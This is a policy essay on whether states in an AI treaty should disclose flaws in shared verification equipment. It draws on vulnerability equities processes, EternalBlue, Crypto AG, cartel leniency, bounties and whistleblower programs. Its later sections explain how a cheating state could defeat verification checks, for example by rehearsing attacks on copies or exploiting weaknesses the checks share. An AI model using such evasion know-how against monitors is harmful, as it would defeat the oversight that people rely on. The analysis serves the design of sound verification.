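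The public learns little about the results. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress's intelligence committees a classified report every year, with a short unclassified appendix. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023. Ten of those disclosures came from reconsidering flaws from earlier years, which suggests that the annual review does release some flaws. The office did not know how many of the 39 the vendors had fixed. Zetter observed in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the government also did not reveal how many flaws it kept. The best outside estimate dates from 2016, when the researcher Jason Healey judged with "moderate confidence" that the NSA held dozens, according to Fortune (2016). The default itself is only executive policy, and Willcockson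 argues in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that Congress should write it into statute.

### Britain and the Global Commission

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process in November 2018, and Australia followed with principles in 2019, as War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, noted. GCHQ also starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw, and if they can't agree, an equity board takes over. The hardest cases go to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. In exceptional cases the Foreign Secretary may have to decide.

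The criteria resemble the American ones: whether anyone can fix the flaw, how badly the agencies need it, and what harm it could do if others found it. GCHQ reconsiders each retained flaw at least once a year, and an independent commissioner oversees the process. Flaws are exempt if a foreign partner has already put them through a similar review or if the product's maker no longer supports it. Putting a defender in charge of the hardest cases is a safeguard, but most of the process still takes place inside an intelligence agency.

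The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of former officials and experts, proposed this practice as a norm in 2018. It said states should create "procedurally transparent frameworks" for deciding whether and when to disclose flaws they know about, and that "the default presumption should be in favor of disclosure". The norm is not binding, and it accepts that states will keep some flaws secret, so a government could follow it and still not disclose a flaw in the tap. China is not known to have published a comparable process.

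### What AI has changed

These procedures work only if the number of flaws is manageable. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by November 13, 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed worldwide that year, more than double the total for 2025. Under the American procedure, a disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the board. No committee can follow those steps for thousands of flaws unless it groups them, or lets an AI system sort them and reviews only the most valuable.

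The US government has so far responded by organizing repairs. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, the cyber defense agency CISA and industry to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order does not mention the equities process or, as *Policy Pulse* complained, specify how flaws found by AI models should reach the people who can repair them. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises for the resulting program, Gold Eagle, were overblown, although it might help organizations decide what to patch first. In September, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the large number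 of flaws found by AI demands changes to the equities process. Daniel had overseen that process in the Obama White House. No new charter is known to have replaced the one from 2017.

AI gives supporters of discretion a new argument, because flaws can now be reported faster than they are fixed. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws that its Mythos model found in other people's software, but maintainers had patched only 75 by May 22, and some asked the company to slow down. When nobody has time to fix a flaw, reporting it increases the number of people who could misuse it. This should matter less for the tap, which has few functions and fixed logic, than for the large commercial programs in the sealed room.

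AI may also shrink the supply of secret flaws that governments rely on. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, the cryptographer Matthew Green expects that companies could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. An agency with fewer flaws left would value each one more and be more reluctant to disclose it. But if the other side is searching with similar tools, a flaw may not stay secret long enough to be worth keeping.

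### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, the stolen NSA tool behind WannaCry, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and former officials described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

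WannaCry followed in May and hit computers in more than 150 countries, briefly disrupting Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). On June 27, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which spread using EternalBlue and other techniques. Its target was Ukraine, but it also crippled multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

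The NSA can fairly reply that the flaw was useful for years and that Microsoft released a fix before either attack. But the agency warned Microsoft only once it had reason to fear that the tool had been stolen. An equities board can judge how useful a flaw is while it stays secret, but has much more trouble judging what will happen if the secret gets out, because that depends on the agency's own security, which the agency has strong reasons to overrate.

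A leaked flaw in a network tap would be useless to ordinary criminals and would not shut down a hospital, but the result could be worse for the agreement. B would learn how to cheat, perhaps long before anyone could replace the taps, and would probably realize that A had kept the method to itself.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had its engineers weaken many of the machines so they could read the customers' messages. In 1978, while President Anwar Sadat of Egypt negotiated with Israel at Camp David under American mediation, the NSA was reading his communications with Cairo.

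Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the arrangement. The BND sold its share soon afterwards, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known of the foreign ownership since 1993.

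The two agencies benefited from secrecy for decades and suffered little when the operation was exposed. The operation also harmed people who had not made the decision, such as Bühler and the staff of the successor company, whose export licenses the Swiss government suspended. The agencies put the weaknesses in themselves, so the operation is not a close match for finding a flaw and keeping it secret. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, so we can't tell from this case whether such a scheme would survive when a hostile government can take the equipment apart. Still, the operation gives any government good reason to suspect verification hardware that a rival helped to build, and to doubt a rival's promise to report any flaws it finds.

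### When the other side relies on the equipment

The NSA had made no promises to foreign Windows users. Under an AI agreement, however, B accepts limits on its own AI program in return for a reliable way to check A, so A undermines what B was promised if it stays silent about a flaw.

An ordinary equities process doesn't weigh another state's losses in their own right. Suppose A applies the American criteria to the flaw in the tap. A's defenders would argue for disclosure, since A relies on the same taps in B's data centers. But B's loss would count only as possible damage to A's foreign relations if the secret came out. The less likely exposure seemed, the less B's interests would count, so a board that followed its own rules could still decide to keep the flaw secret. The requirement of a lawful purpose should at least stop A from using the flaw to cheat, but it probably wouldn't stop A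 from keeping it as insurance or to watch for B's spying.

Each state could adapt its process by giving the officials responsible for the agreement a vote, or even a veto. Publishing figures, as the Global Commission's norm might suggest, is difficult. In a year with 100,000 disclosures, a figure of "39 flaws" reveals no secrets. But if A announced that it was keeping one flaw in a tap with a handful of functions, B would know a flaw existed and would start looking for it.

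The agencies' argument about catching spies also doesn't require a permanent right to stay silent. A would need weeks or months to watch the leak, and the parties could allow this by circulating the details later. That would not fully satisfy an agency worried about its sources, because someone at the technical secretariat would still know.

### Good faith and an unused flaw

Treaty law does not clearly settle whether A may keep a flaw secret if it never uses it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. A could argue that it does, because it stays under the limit and does not interfere with B's equipment. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice held that good faith does not in itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. Cold War practice also supports A's position. In the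 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of verification, or to impede them by deliberate concealment. They did not promise to tell each other what those satellites were missing.

But each of those satellites belonged to the state that relied on it, while B relies on the tap because A agreed that its results would count. In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the same court read good faith as requiring the parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that lets it achieve its purpose. If the purpose is mutual assurance, A defeats it by letting B trust a check that A knows is broken. A verification system would probably also require each state to vouch for the equipment periodically, for example by approving a design or signing off on newly installed taps. If A signs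 while it knows of a serious flaw, it has misled B even if it never exploits the flaw. A can therefore honestly stay silent only for a very short time, perhaps only between finding a flaw and the next signature.

A doesn't need a secret flaw for insurance either. The Vienna Convention lets a party suspend or end a treaty after the other side's material breach, and negotiators could add a quick procedure for doing so. The flaw adds the ability to respond in secret. If B later discovered the forbidden work in A's data centers, it couldn't know that A had started only after B did.

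## The case for rewards and amnesty

A binding duty to report deters silence only if someone can show that a state knew about the flaw, and national discretion leaves the decision to agencies that may prefer to keep the flaw to themselves. Supporters of rewards and amnesty expect governments and people to report a flaw when reporting leaves them better off than silence. A reward gives the reporter a benefit, such as money or new equipment. Amnesty reduces or waives the penalty for reporting late or for having used the flaw.

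Governments, companies and individuals need different terms. A government cares about its security and its standing. A company that hosts the taps worries about lawsuits, lost business while engineers replace the equipment, and its own government's reaction. An engineer may know of a flaw that the government has ordered its laboratories to keep secret, and could go to prison for revealing it. A prize of $20,000 might persuade a graduate student to spend a summer looking for flaws, but it would not sway a defense ministry and would be too little for an engineer who could never go home again after reporting one.

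### Bounties and safe harbor

Software companies have paid outsiders to report flaws since the 1990s, in programs known as bug bounties. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in October 2025. Governments have tried them too. In the Pentagon's first bounty, in 2016, more than 1,400 people signed up and found 138 valid flaws, at a total cost of about $150,000. But the Pentagon opened only public websites to them and was paying to fix its own property, so nobody had to disclose anything to a rival.

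AI companies now offer bounties for reports of dangerous behavior in their models. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Google pays up to $20,000 and Anthropic up to $35,000, while OpenAI offers $25,000 to anyone who can get past all its safeguards on a set of biological questions. OpenAI's broader program, which began in July 2025, had rewarded only six reports, and its recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. The most likely reason, according to the essay, is that the systems were already fairly robust. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects. A treaty bounty would need a jointly appointed panel that explains its decisions to both states, since neither would trust a judge with an interest in rejecting reports.

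The Anthropic bounty and OpenAI's biological bounty also require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Under a treaty, such an agreement would have to leave the finder free to report the flaw to the secretariat, because otherwise a company could use a bounty to buy a researcher's silence.

Researchers also need a safe harbor, a promise that nobody will prosecute or sue them for looking for flaws. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American anti-hacking law. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws to extort money, and it can't stop a private lawsuit. An engineer who reports a flaw in a network tap to a joint secretariat may also violate secrecy or export laws. Each state would have to amend those laws, and companies would need the same protection.

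*Expanding Leniency to Fight Collusion and Corruption* (Spagnolo, 2016) describes a similar gap in competition law. A company that confesses to rigging bids may receive immunity from the competition authority but still face charges for bribing the officials involved. If it expects those charges, it may not confess.

### What pilots get for admitting a mistake

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what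 it learns.

Pilots who report to this Aviation Safety Reporting System get limited immunity. The FAA waives the fine or suspension if:

- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it
- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

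The FAA can still record that a violation took place. NASA has received well over a million reports, so the terms clearly attract people.

An AI agreement could borrow these terms for a state that missed its reporting deadline because a contractor overlooked a note. They would not help with deliberate exploitation, which the aviation program excludes and which would worry the other side most. Anonymity wouldn't carry over well either, because removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands but hides very little in an agreement between two states. The feature most worth copying is the separation between receiving reports and deciding on penalties, so a technical secretariat that does the first should not also do the second.

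### How cartels confess

Competition law deals with deliberate wrongdoing. Companies that secretly fix prices profit from it and so have a strong reason to keep quiet. Since 1993 the United States has promised automatic immunity to the first company that confesses before an investigation begins, and to its employees who cooperate. Other members of the cartel can still face full penalties. Most rich countries now have a similar "leniency" program.

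It is hard to tell whether leniency works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how leniency should change the number of cartels discovered and tested the model on 20 years of US cases. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should then fall, because there are fewer left to find. Miller's tests were consistent with both effects.

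Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, compared cartel cases in the EU and Spain, which introduced leniency 12 years apart. Soon after a program began, the duration of detected cartels roughly doubled, but in the long run it fell by more than half. They attribute the initial rise to fragile cartels collapsing at once, which leaves authorities to find the long-lived ones, and the later fall to newer cartels being less stable. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed and can't say whether leniency makes undetected cartels more stable.

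In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every cartel. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play companies in competing pairs. Talking about prices counted as forming a cartel, which carried a 10% risk of detection each round and a fine of 200 points. Some pairs played without leniency. In others, a player who alone reported the cartel paid no fine, or collected the partner's fine as a reward. The rates below cover pairs that were not already in a cartel, and cartels that had formed.

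| Rule | Rate at which pairs formed cartels | Rate at which players reported cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Leniency | 17.8% | 50.7% |
| Reward | 22.0% | 93.7% |

Leniency cut cartel formation and greatly increased reporting. Rewards brought prices down to competitive levels but did not reduce cartel formation more than leniency had. In many of the cartels that still formed under the reward rule, one player agreed to fix prices mainly to report the other and collect the reward.

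Other experiments are less encouraging. *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) notes that when participants can talk freely, as real conspirators do, recent studies have found leniency no better at deterring cartels than ordinary enforcement. In the paper's own experiment, participants confessed less often if they would still have to compensate the cartel's victims. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided all fines by being the first to confess to a European cartel, but it still faces damages claims in several countries. An amnesty from the secretariat would have the same weakness if the other state remained free to respond with tariffs or export controls.

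Cartel members also have a stronger reason to confess than states would. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, a later experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014), found that under leniency a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own. Players were mainly afraid that their partner would confess first. If A finds a flaw alone, it has no partner to fear. B may have found the same flaw, and an amnesty limited to the first reporter would then give both a reason to hurry. But companies that fix prices together know about each other, while A can only guess what B has found. B's report would also reveal the flaw without proving that A knew of it, so A could stay silent and lose only its secret.

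### What amnesty has to offer, and what it costs

Suppose the penalty for silence is *F* and a silent state has a 0.2 chance of exposure. Its expected penalty is then 0.2*F*. A state that has already missed the deadline or used the flaw will confess only if amnesty cuts the penalty for confessing below 0.2*F*, or if a reward makes up the difference. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and leaves out, for now, the value of the flaw itself.

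| Terms | Expected cost of silence | Net cost of confessing | State's best choice | Expected cost of having exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 100, no amnesty | 20 | 100 | Stay silent | 20 |
| *F* = 100, amnesty cuts the penalty to 50 | 20 | 50 | Stay silent | 20 |
| *F* = 100, amnesty cuts the penalty to 50, reward of 35 | 20 | 15 | Confess | 15 |
| *F* = 100, amnesty cuts the penalty to 10 | 20 | 10 | Confess | 10 |
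| *F* = 200, amnesty cuts the penalty to 20 | 40 | 20 | Confess | 20 |

Halving the penalty for a state that confesses changes nothing, because the expected penalty for silence is still much lower. Cutting it to 10 produces a confession, but a state that knows about the amnesty in advance can exploit the flaw and confess later, which lowers its expected penalty from 20 to 10. At a fixed penalty and a fixed chance of exposure, every amnesty that works lowers the expected penalty for exploiting the flaw, because a state confesses only if it expects a smaller penalty than it would for staying silent. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, found a similar danger in a model of cartels. If companies are patient enough, leniency doesn't work and may even increase collusion.

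The last row shows one way to restore deterrence, by doubling the penalty for states that stay silent. This works in theory, but a great power might refuse to accept the higher penalty, and the other side might not dare to impose it. Raising the chance of exposure would be better. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.5 with *F* at 100, the expected penalty for silence would be 50. The parties could then keep a penalty of 40 for states that confess, and a guilty state would still prefer to confess. The expected penalty for exploiting the flaw would be 40, twice as much as before the amnesty.

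Brisset and Peterlé's experiment includes a similar jump in risk. Once an investigation began, the authority had a 75% chance of proving the cartel and imposing a fine of 5, so silence cost 3.75 on average. The first player to confess then paid 1. Real companies often wait for an investigation before they apply for leniency. A secretariat with the power to open an inquiry and demand documents might therefore get confessions that a standing offer of amnesty would not.

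Confession is harder to encourage when the flaw is valuable. If keeping the flaw is worth 30 to a state that faces a penalty of 10 for confessing late, the state would lose 40 by confessing and avoid an expected penalty of 20, so it needs a reward of more than 20. A state still within the deadline would lose 30 and avoid the same expected 20, so it needs a reward of more than 10. Amnesty doesn't help this state because it has no penalty to waive, yet the parties would most like to encourage states like this one, which have found a flaw and not yet done anything wrong.

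### Searching, late reporting and past use

An agreement should treat amnesty for searching, for late reporting and for past use separately, because they affect deterrence differently.

Amnesty for searching for flaws can be complete, because a state that attacks a replica of the tap in its own laboratory harms nobody. The usual bug bounty rules could set the limits. Searchers would have to report what they found, take no secrets, and leave deployed equipment alone unless both states agreed to the test.

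Late reports should receive a partial amnesty. If reporting an overlooked note brought the full penalty, an official who found one in an old file would be tempted to destroy it. One option, based on the aviation rules, is to waive the penalty for an honest oversight but still record the breach. For a deliberate delay, the remaining penalty could grow each month, so that a state always gains by confessing sooner.

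Amnesty for past use is the most dangerous, since a state that expects it has less to lose by cheating or spying. Under conditions borrowed from cartel law, the state would have to stop at once, hand over its records and confess before anyone else reported the flaw. Since April 2022 the US Justice Department has also required companies to come forward promptly after discovering their own wrongdoing, which makes it harder to profit for years and confess when the risk of getting caught rises. A state should also give up what it gained, but that may be impossible. Even if A deleted an illegally trained model while B's inspectors watched, B couldn't be sure that no copy existed, and A's engineers would remember what they had learned. Past use should therefore always carry some penalty.

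When the equipment first goes into service, the parties could offer a short, one-time period of full amnesty for flaws found during development. This would sacrifice little deterrence, because a penalty can't deter something that has already happened. If they repeated the offer with every new generation of taps, states would learn to wait for the next amnesty before reporting flaws.

### Engineers who defy their government

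Insiders could raise the chance of exposure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a whistleblower program designed to work when a government watches its own engineers. They would require the prover to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby office that the verifier has secured, because encrypted messages don't help someone with a camera over the desk or spyware on the computer. All visits could last the same amount of time so that a whistleblower's would not stand out.

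During a visit, employees could check what their employer has declared about their work and say whether it is true. Both states would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation but could not remove code, data or model weights. The program could also offer money and asylum, and it could discourage invented accusations by paying only for claims that the verifier independently confirms.

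This design would also suit unreported flaws, with some changes. An employee who knows about a flaw has to explain it well enough for the secretariat to reproduce it, which may take more detail than Baker and colleagues would normally allow. But there may be few people to ask. One researcher they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another counted at least 200 serious ones in Europe. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to talk.

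A government could respond by having a few carefully chosen loyalists, or AI agents, search for flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but would then be a potential witness.

Most whistleblowers don't seem to act mainly for money. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 13% received death threats. The cases come from lists of well-known whistleblowers, mostly American, so they are weak evidence about people who stayed silent or about engineers in an authoritarian state. They probably understate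 the risks such an engineer would face.

Protection therefore seems more urgent than a large prize. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe-conduct papers and secure transit, and would void any contract that forbids them to speak. But it covers people who reveal dangerous AI activities, which may not include someone who reveals an unused flaw, so the text should explicitly cover that case. It should also protect engineers who helped to exploit a flaw, since they know the most about it. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit.

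Payments may still help. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites American experience that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase good tips, and Beri and Baker recommend a share of 10% to 30%. If a state's penalty is the loss of inspection rights, however, there is no fine to share, so the parties would need a joint fund for fixed awards.

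*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. A year is plausibly enough to open an office and hire staff. Persuading a government to send engineers from its military laboratories there may take much longer, because the other side could use every visit to recruit a spy.

### Planted flaws, delayed confessions and junk reports

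Rewards give people a reason to create the problems they are paid to report, as some players did in the 2008 experiment when they set traps. If A builds part of the tap, it could leave a subtle error in the design, pretend to discover it a year later and collect the reward. The simplest remedy is to pay no reward for a flaw in a component that the reporting party designed or built. The builder would still qualify for amnesty if the error was honest, but it would have less reason to look for flaws in the part it knows best. An engineer could also plant a flaw and have a friend report it, so the fund could hold back payment until investigators had traced how the flaw got there. Planting a flaw should never qualify for amnesty.

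A state can also plan its confession in advance. If confessing reduces the penalty to 10% of the full amount, a calculating government would exploit the flaw until it thought the chance of exposure was about to pass 10%, and then report. Waiting is less attractive if the penalty for confessing rises with every month of use, and rises sharply once an inquiry opens. The secretariat shouldn't end amnesty completely at that point, because it may still need the guilty state's records to find out what happened.

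AI has made trivial or false reports easy to produce. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. OpenAI requires an attack on its agents to work at least half the time, but that would be a bad rule for a verification system, because a cheat who can rehearse on a replica may need an attack to work only once. The secretariat could instead ask for a test that its own engineers can repeat, use AI to sort the submissions, and charge outside researchers a small deposit that it refunds for any report made in good faith.

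A state might also flood the secretariat with two thousand vague warnings, hide a real flaw among them and later claim that it had reported everything. Amnesty should therefore cover only flaws that the secretariat can reproduce from the report. A state that openly asks for help with an unconfirmed result should get some extra time.

### What could reward a great power

Cash would not persuade the United States or China to give up a useful flaw. The incentives below are proposals that nobody has tested on a flaw in shared verification equipment.

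The parties could pay for replacement equipment from a joint fund, no matter who reported the flaw. Brisset and Peterlé tested a similar idea with cartels, using a fund to compensate victims so that the company that confessed didn't have to. The fund partly reversed the drop in confessions that having to pay damages had caused. A joint fund for equipment would make honest reporting less expensive without creating much incentive to plant flaws. It could also compensate companies whose data centers have to shut down during the work. But it would only bring the reporter's repair bill closer to zero, so it could not make up for losing a flaw that a government valued highly.

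A state that reports a flaw would gain from a credit on its inspection quota. Nuclear treaties have often limited how many inspections each side may carry out in a year, and an AI agreement could do the same. The credit should take the form of extra inspections abroad, which are worth most to a state that wants to know whether the other side is complying. Fewer inspections at home would appeal most to a state with something to hide, which could report a minor flaw to protect a major one.

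The government that reports a flaw could also be given more influence over the redesign, for example by proposing the first repair or chairing the group that chooses one. Governments value that kind of control, and the one that found the flaw probably understands it best. But if A reported the flaw, B would have good reason to worry that A did so to get a chance to insert another. B would need a veto and enough time to examine the new design, and with those safeguards A's extra influence might not be worth much.

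## The case for building a regime that survives unreported flaws

Reporting duties, review boards and rewards all depend on a government choosing to report the flaws it finds. Engineers can instead make a flaw less useful to whoever hides it. Supporters of this approach expect rivals to keep some flaws secret whatever a treaty demands, so they want a system in which even several hidden flaws would not let a state cheat with any confidence.

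### The covert adversary

The approach rests on a model from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) considers parties who compute something together without showing each other their private data. Cryptographers had usually planned for either a "semi-honest" party, which follows the protocol but searches every message for secrets, or a "malicious" one, which may do anything. Planning only for semi-honest parties gives weak protection, and protection against malicious ones was too slow for most uses. Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary between the two, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, because the embarrassment of exposure would be too damaging for them.

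Their definition uses a number between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor ε. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. The guarantee has to scale with *p* because a party that cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most one time in a hundred. In one of their protocols, a party prepares ten scrambled copies of a calculation. The other party opens nine at random, checks them and uses the tenth. Someone who tampered with one copy escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened, so ε is about 0.9, and the risk of being caught discourages cheating without ruling it out.

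A treaty would deter cheating less than the strictest version of this model, in which a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the looser versions, in which a caught cheat may still learn something, to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. Nobody can fully take back what a state gains from a forbidden AI model, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

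The model also assumes that every accusation is true. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a variant in which the honest parties can produce a certificate that proves to outsiders who cheated, without revealing their own private data. In a data center, though, a failed check may only mean a technical fault. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, and so teach inspectors to ignore them. Cankaya wants the two states to learn from trials what typical false alarms look like, and to agree on a series of deeper investigations that ends by attributing the failed check to either an error or a government. The draft doesn't specify what those investigations would involve, though the deterrent depends on their quality.

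### Rehearsing on a copy

Cankaya uses the covert adversary because it favors the defender. Unlike an openly hostile state, a covert one has to stay hidden every time it commits a violation. If each violation carries only a 5% risk of detection, a state that commits 60 of them has less than a 5% chance of escaping detection altogether, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046.

That calculation treats each violation as a separate gamble, but a state can undermine it by rehearsing in secret. The state can test attacks on its own copy of the equipment and discard any that ever fail. If an attack has worked hundreds of times on the copy, the sixtieth use in a real data center is hardly riskier than the first. Cankaya concedes the point but replies that the attack would still have to get past every layer of the system at once and rely on something that open testing had missed. It would also have to keep the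 verifier's devices producing believable output, because the verifier would notice missing fingerprints.

A copy also includes only what the state knows about the original, so it can't show which records the verifier will pick next month or whether an engineer is talking to a foreign intelligence service. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that verifiers may need to keep the content of some tests secret, since a prover that knew the content could prepare computations that pass the tests and defeat their purpose. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat has to worry about checks it has never seen.

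None of this deters a state that doesn't mind being caught. A government might accept near-certain detection if it expected a forbidden system to give it a decisive lead within months, which is why Cankaya notes that penalties have to arrive in time.

### Three checks and a shared weakness

Suppose a cheat has to pass three checks, each of which misses it with probability 0.1. If the checks are independent, it escapes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The table shows how flaws change that figure.

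| Situation | Chance of escaping all three checks |
|---|---|
| Independent checks, no known flaw | 0.001 |
| The cheat knows a flaw that defeats one check | 0.01 |
| The cheat knows separate flaws that defeat two checks | 0.1 |
| The checks share a weakness, so whatever fools one fools all | about 0.1 |
| The cheat has confirmed on a copy that its method exploits the shared weakness | close to 1 |

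If all three checks share the same weakness, together they protect no better than one. Even if only one in twenty of each check's misses has a cause that affects all three, the chance of escape is about 0.006, nearly six times the figure for independent checks.

Suppose that state A gains 100 if it cheats successfully and loses 500 if it is caught. Cheating then benefits A only if its chance of escape is above 83%. Flaws in one or two checks don't raise its chance that high, so A gives up almost nothing by reporting them.

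But A also gains less from reporting, because B can't do much with the same flaw either and A has no urgent need of a repair. Redundancy leaves A close to indifferent about reporting, and a modest reward, such as a few extra inspections, might be enough to persuade it to report. Redundancy also gives states a motive to collect flaws. A state that already knows how to defeat two checks has good reason to keep quiet while it looks for a way past the third. If both states do this, the system may have only one working check left while everyone still counts three.

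### How design changes the incentive to report

**Independent layers** of verification make a flaw in any one of them less valuable. Baker and colleagues describe six that they consider largely independent: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure power use and other signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. For example, a flaw in a network tap doesn't change the readings on a power meter. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because anyone who finds and exploits a hardware flaw may disclose it.

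But the layers have to cover every route to a violation. A rational cheat takes the route where detection is least likely, so three excellent checks in a declared data center won't detect a secret one. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. The 0.1 per check is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

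Separately built devices are less likely to share a weakness, so Cankaya wants several sets of computers in the sealed room. A flaw in one set then produces a disagreement and an investigation instead of a false clean verdict. But diversity is hard to achieve. One research prototype that Cankaya cites was meant to spread work across different processors that nobody fully trusted, but its builders demonstrated it with 30 identical ones.

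Separate devices also weaken one of the best reasons to report a flaw, which is that a flaw in identical equipment exposes both states. If A finds a flaw that exists only in the devices B designed, A can stay silent without fearing that B will use the same flaw against it. The parties would be accepting a weaker motive to report in exchange for a smaller loss when nobody does. That looks like a good trade if they expect little honesty, but they couldn't count on self-interest to get such flaws reported.

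**Random replacement** makes a collection of flaws less durable. Cankaya wants components that inspectors can remove with almost no notice and take to a laboratory, and Baker and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of devices. Both measures risk exposing a state that has tampered with equipment, but they don't remove a design flaw if the new device has the same design as the old one. The parties could go further by approving several designs and switching between them unpredictably. If each of three checks had a 20% chance every year of getting a different design, a state with a flaw in each would have only a 26% chance of still being able to use all three after two years. However, both states would have to examine every design, and each one could bring new flaws.

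**Open designs** let more people search for flaws. One researcher told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. Closed designs get less outside scrutiny. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. If a state keeps a flaw in an open design secret, a university group might soon find and publish it. Openness also helps a cheat build an accurate copy of the taps, but the prover has them in its own buildings and could probably work out much of their design anyway. Secrecy therefore seems more useful for the verifier's choice of tests than for the hardware.

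The cost of repair also matters, because a state that reports an expensive flaw can leave itself with a large bill. If the flaw were in the security features of the AI chips, the repair could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100s would cost $120 billion. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Reporting a flaw costs a state less when the verification devices are cheap and separate from the chips.

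### Testing the system together

Joint red teams are meant to find flaws before either state has built anything that relies on them. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the technology, then subjecting it to "world-class red teaming", and only then manufacturing it. For the red teaming, they suggest either attacks by intelligence agencies or an international competition run by NIST, the US standards institute.

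A public contest has a good precedent in AES, the encryption standard that NIST chose through an open competition won by two Belgian cryptographers. But China would have reason to distrust a contest that NIST ran alone. In 2013, news reports based on leaked documents indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST later withdrew the standard. A contest for treaty equipment would need organizers and judges from both sides, and prizes for breaking designs as well as for submitting them.

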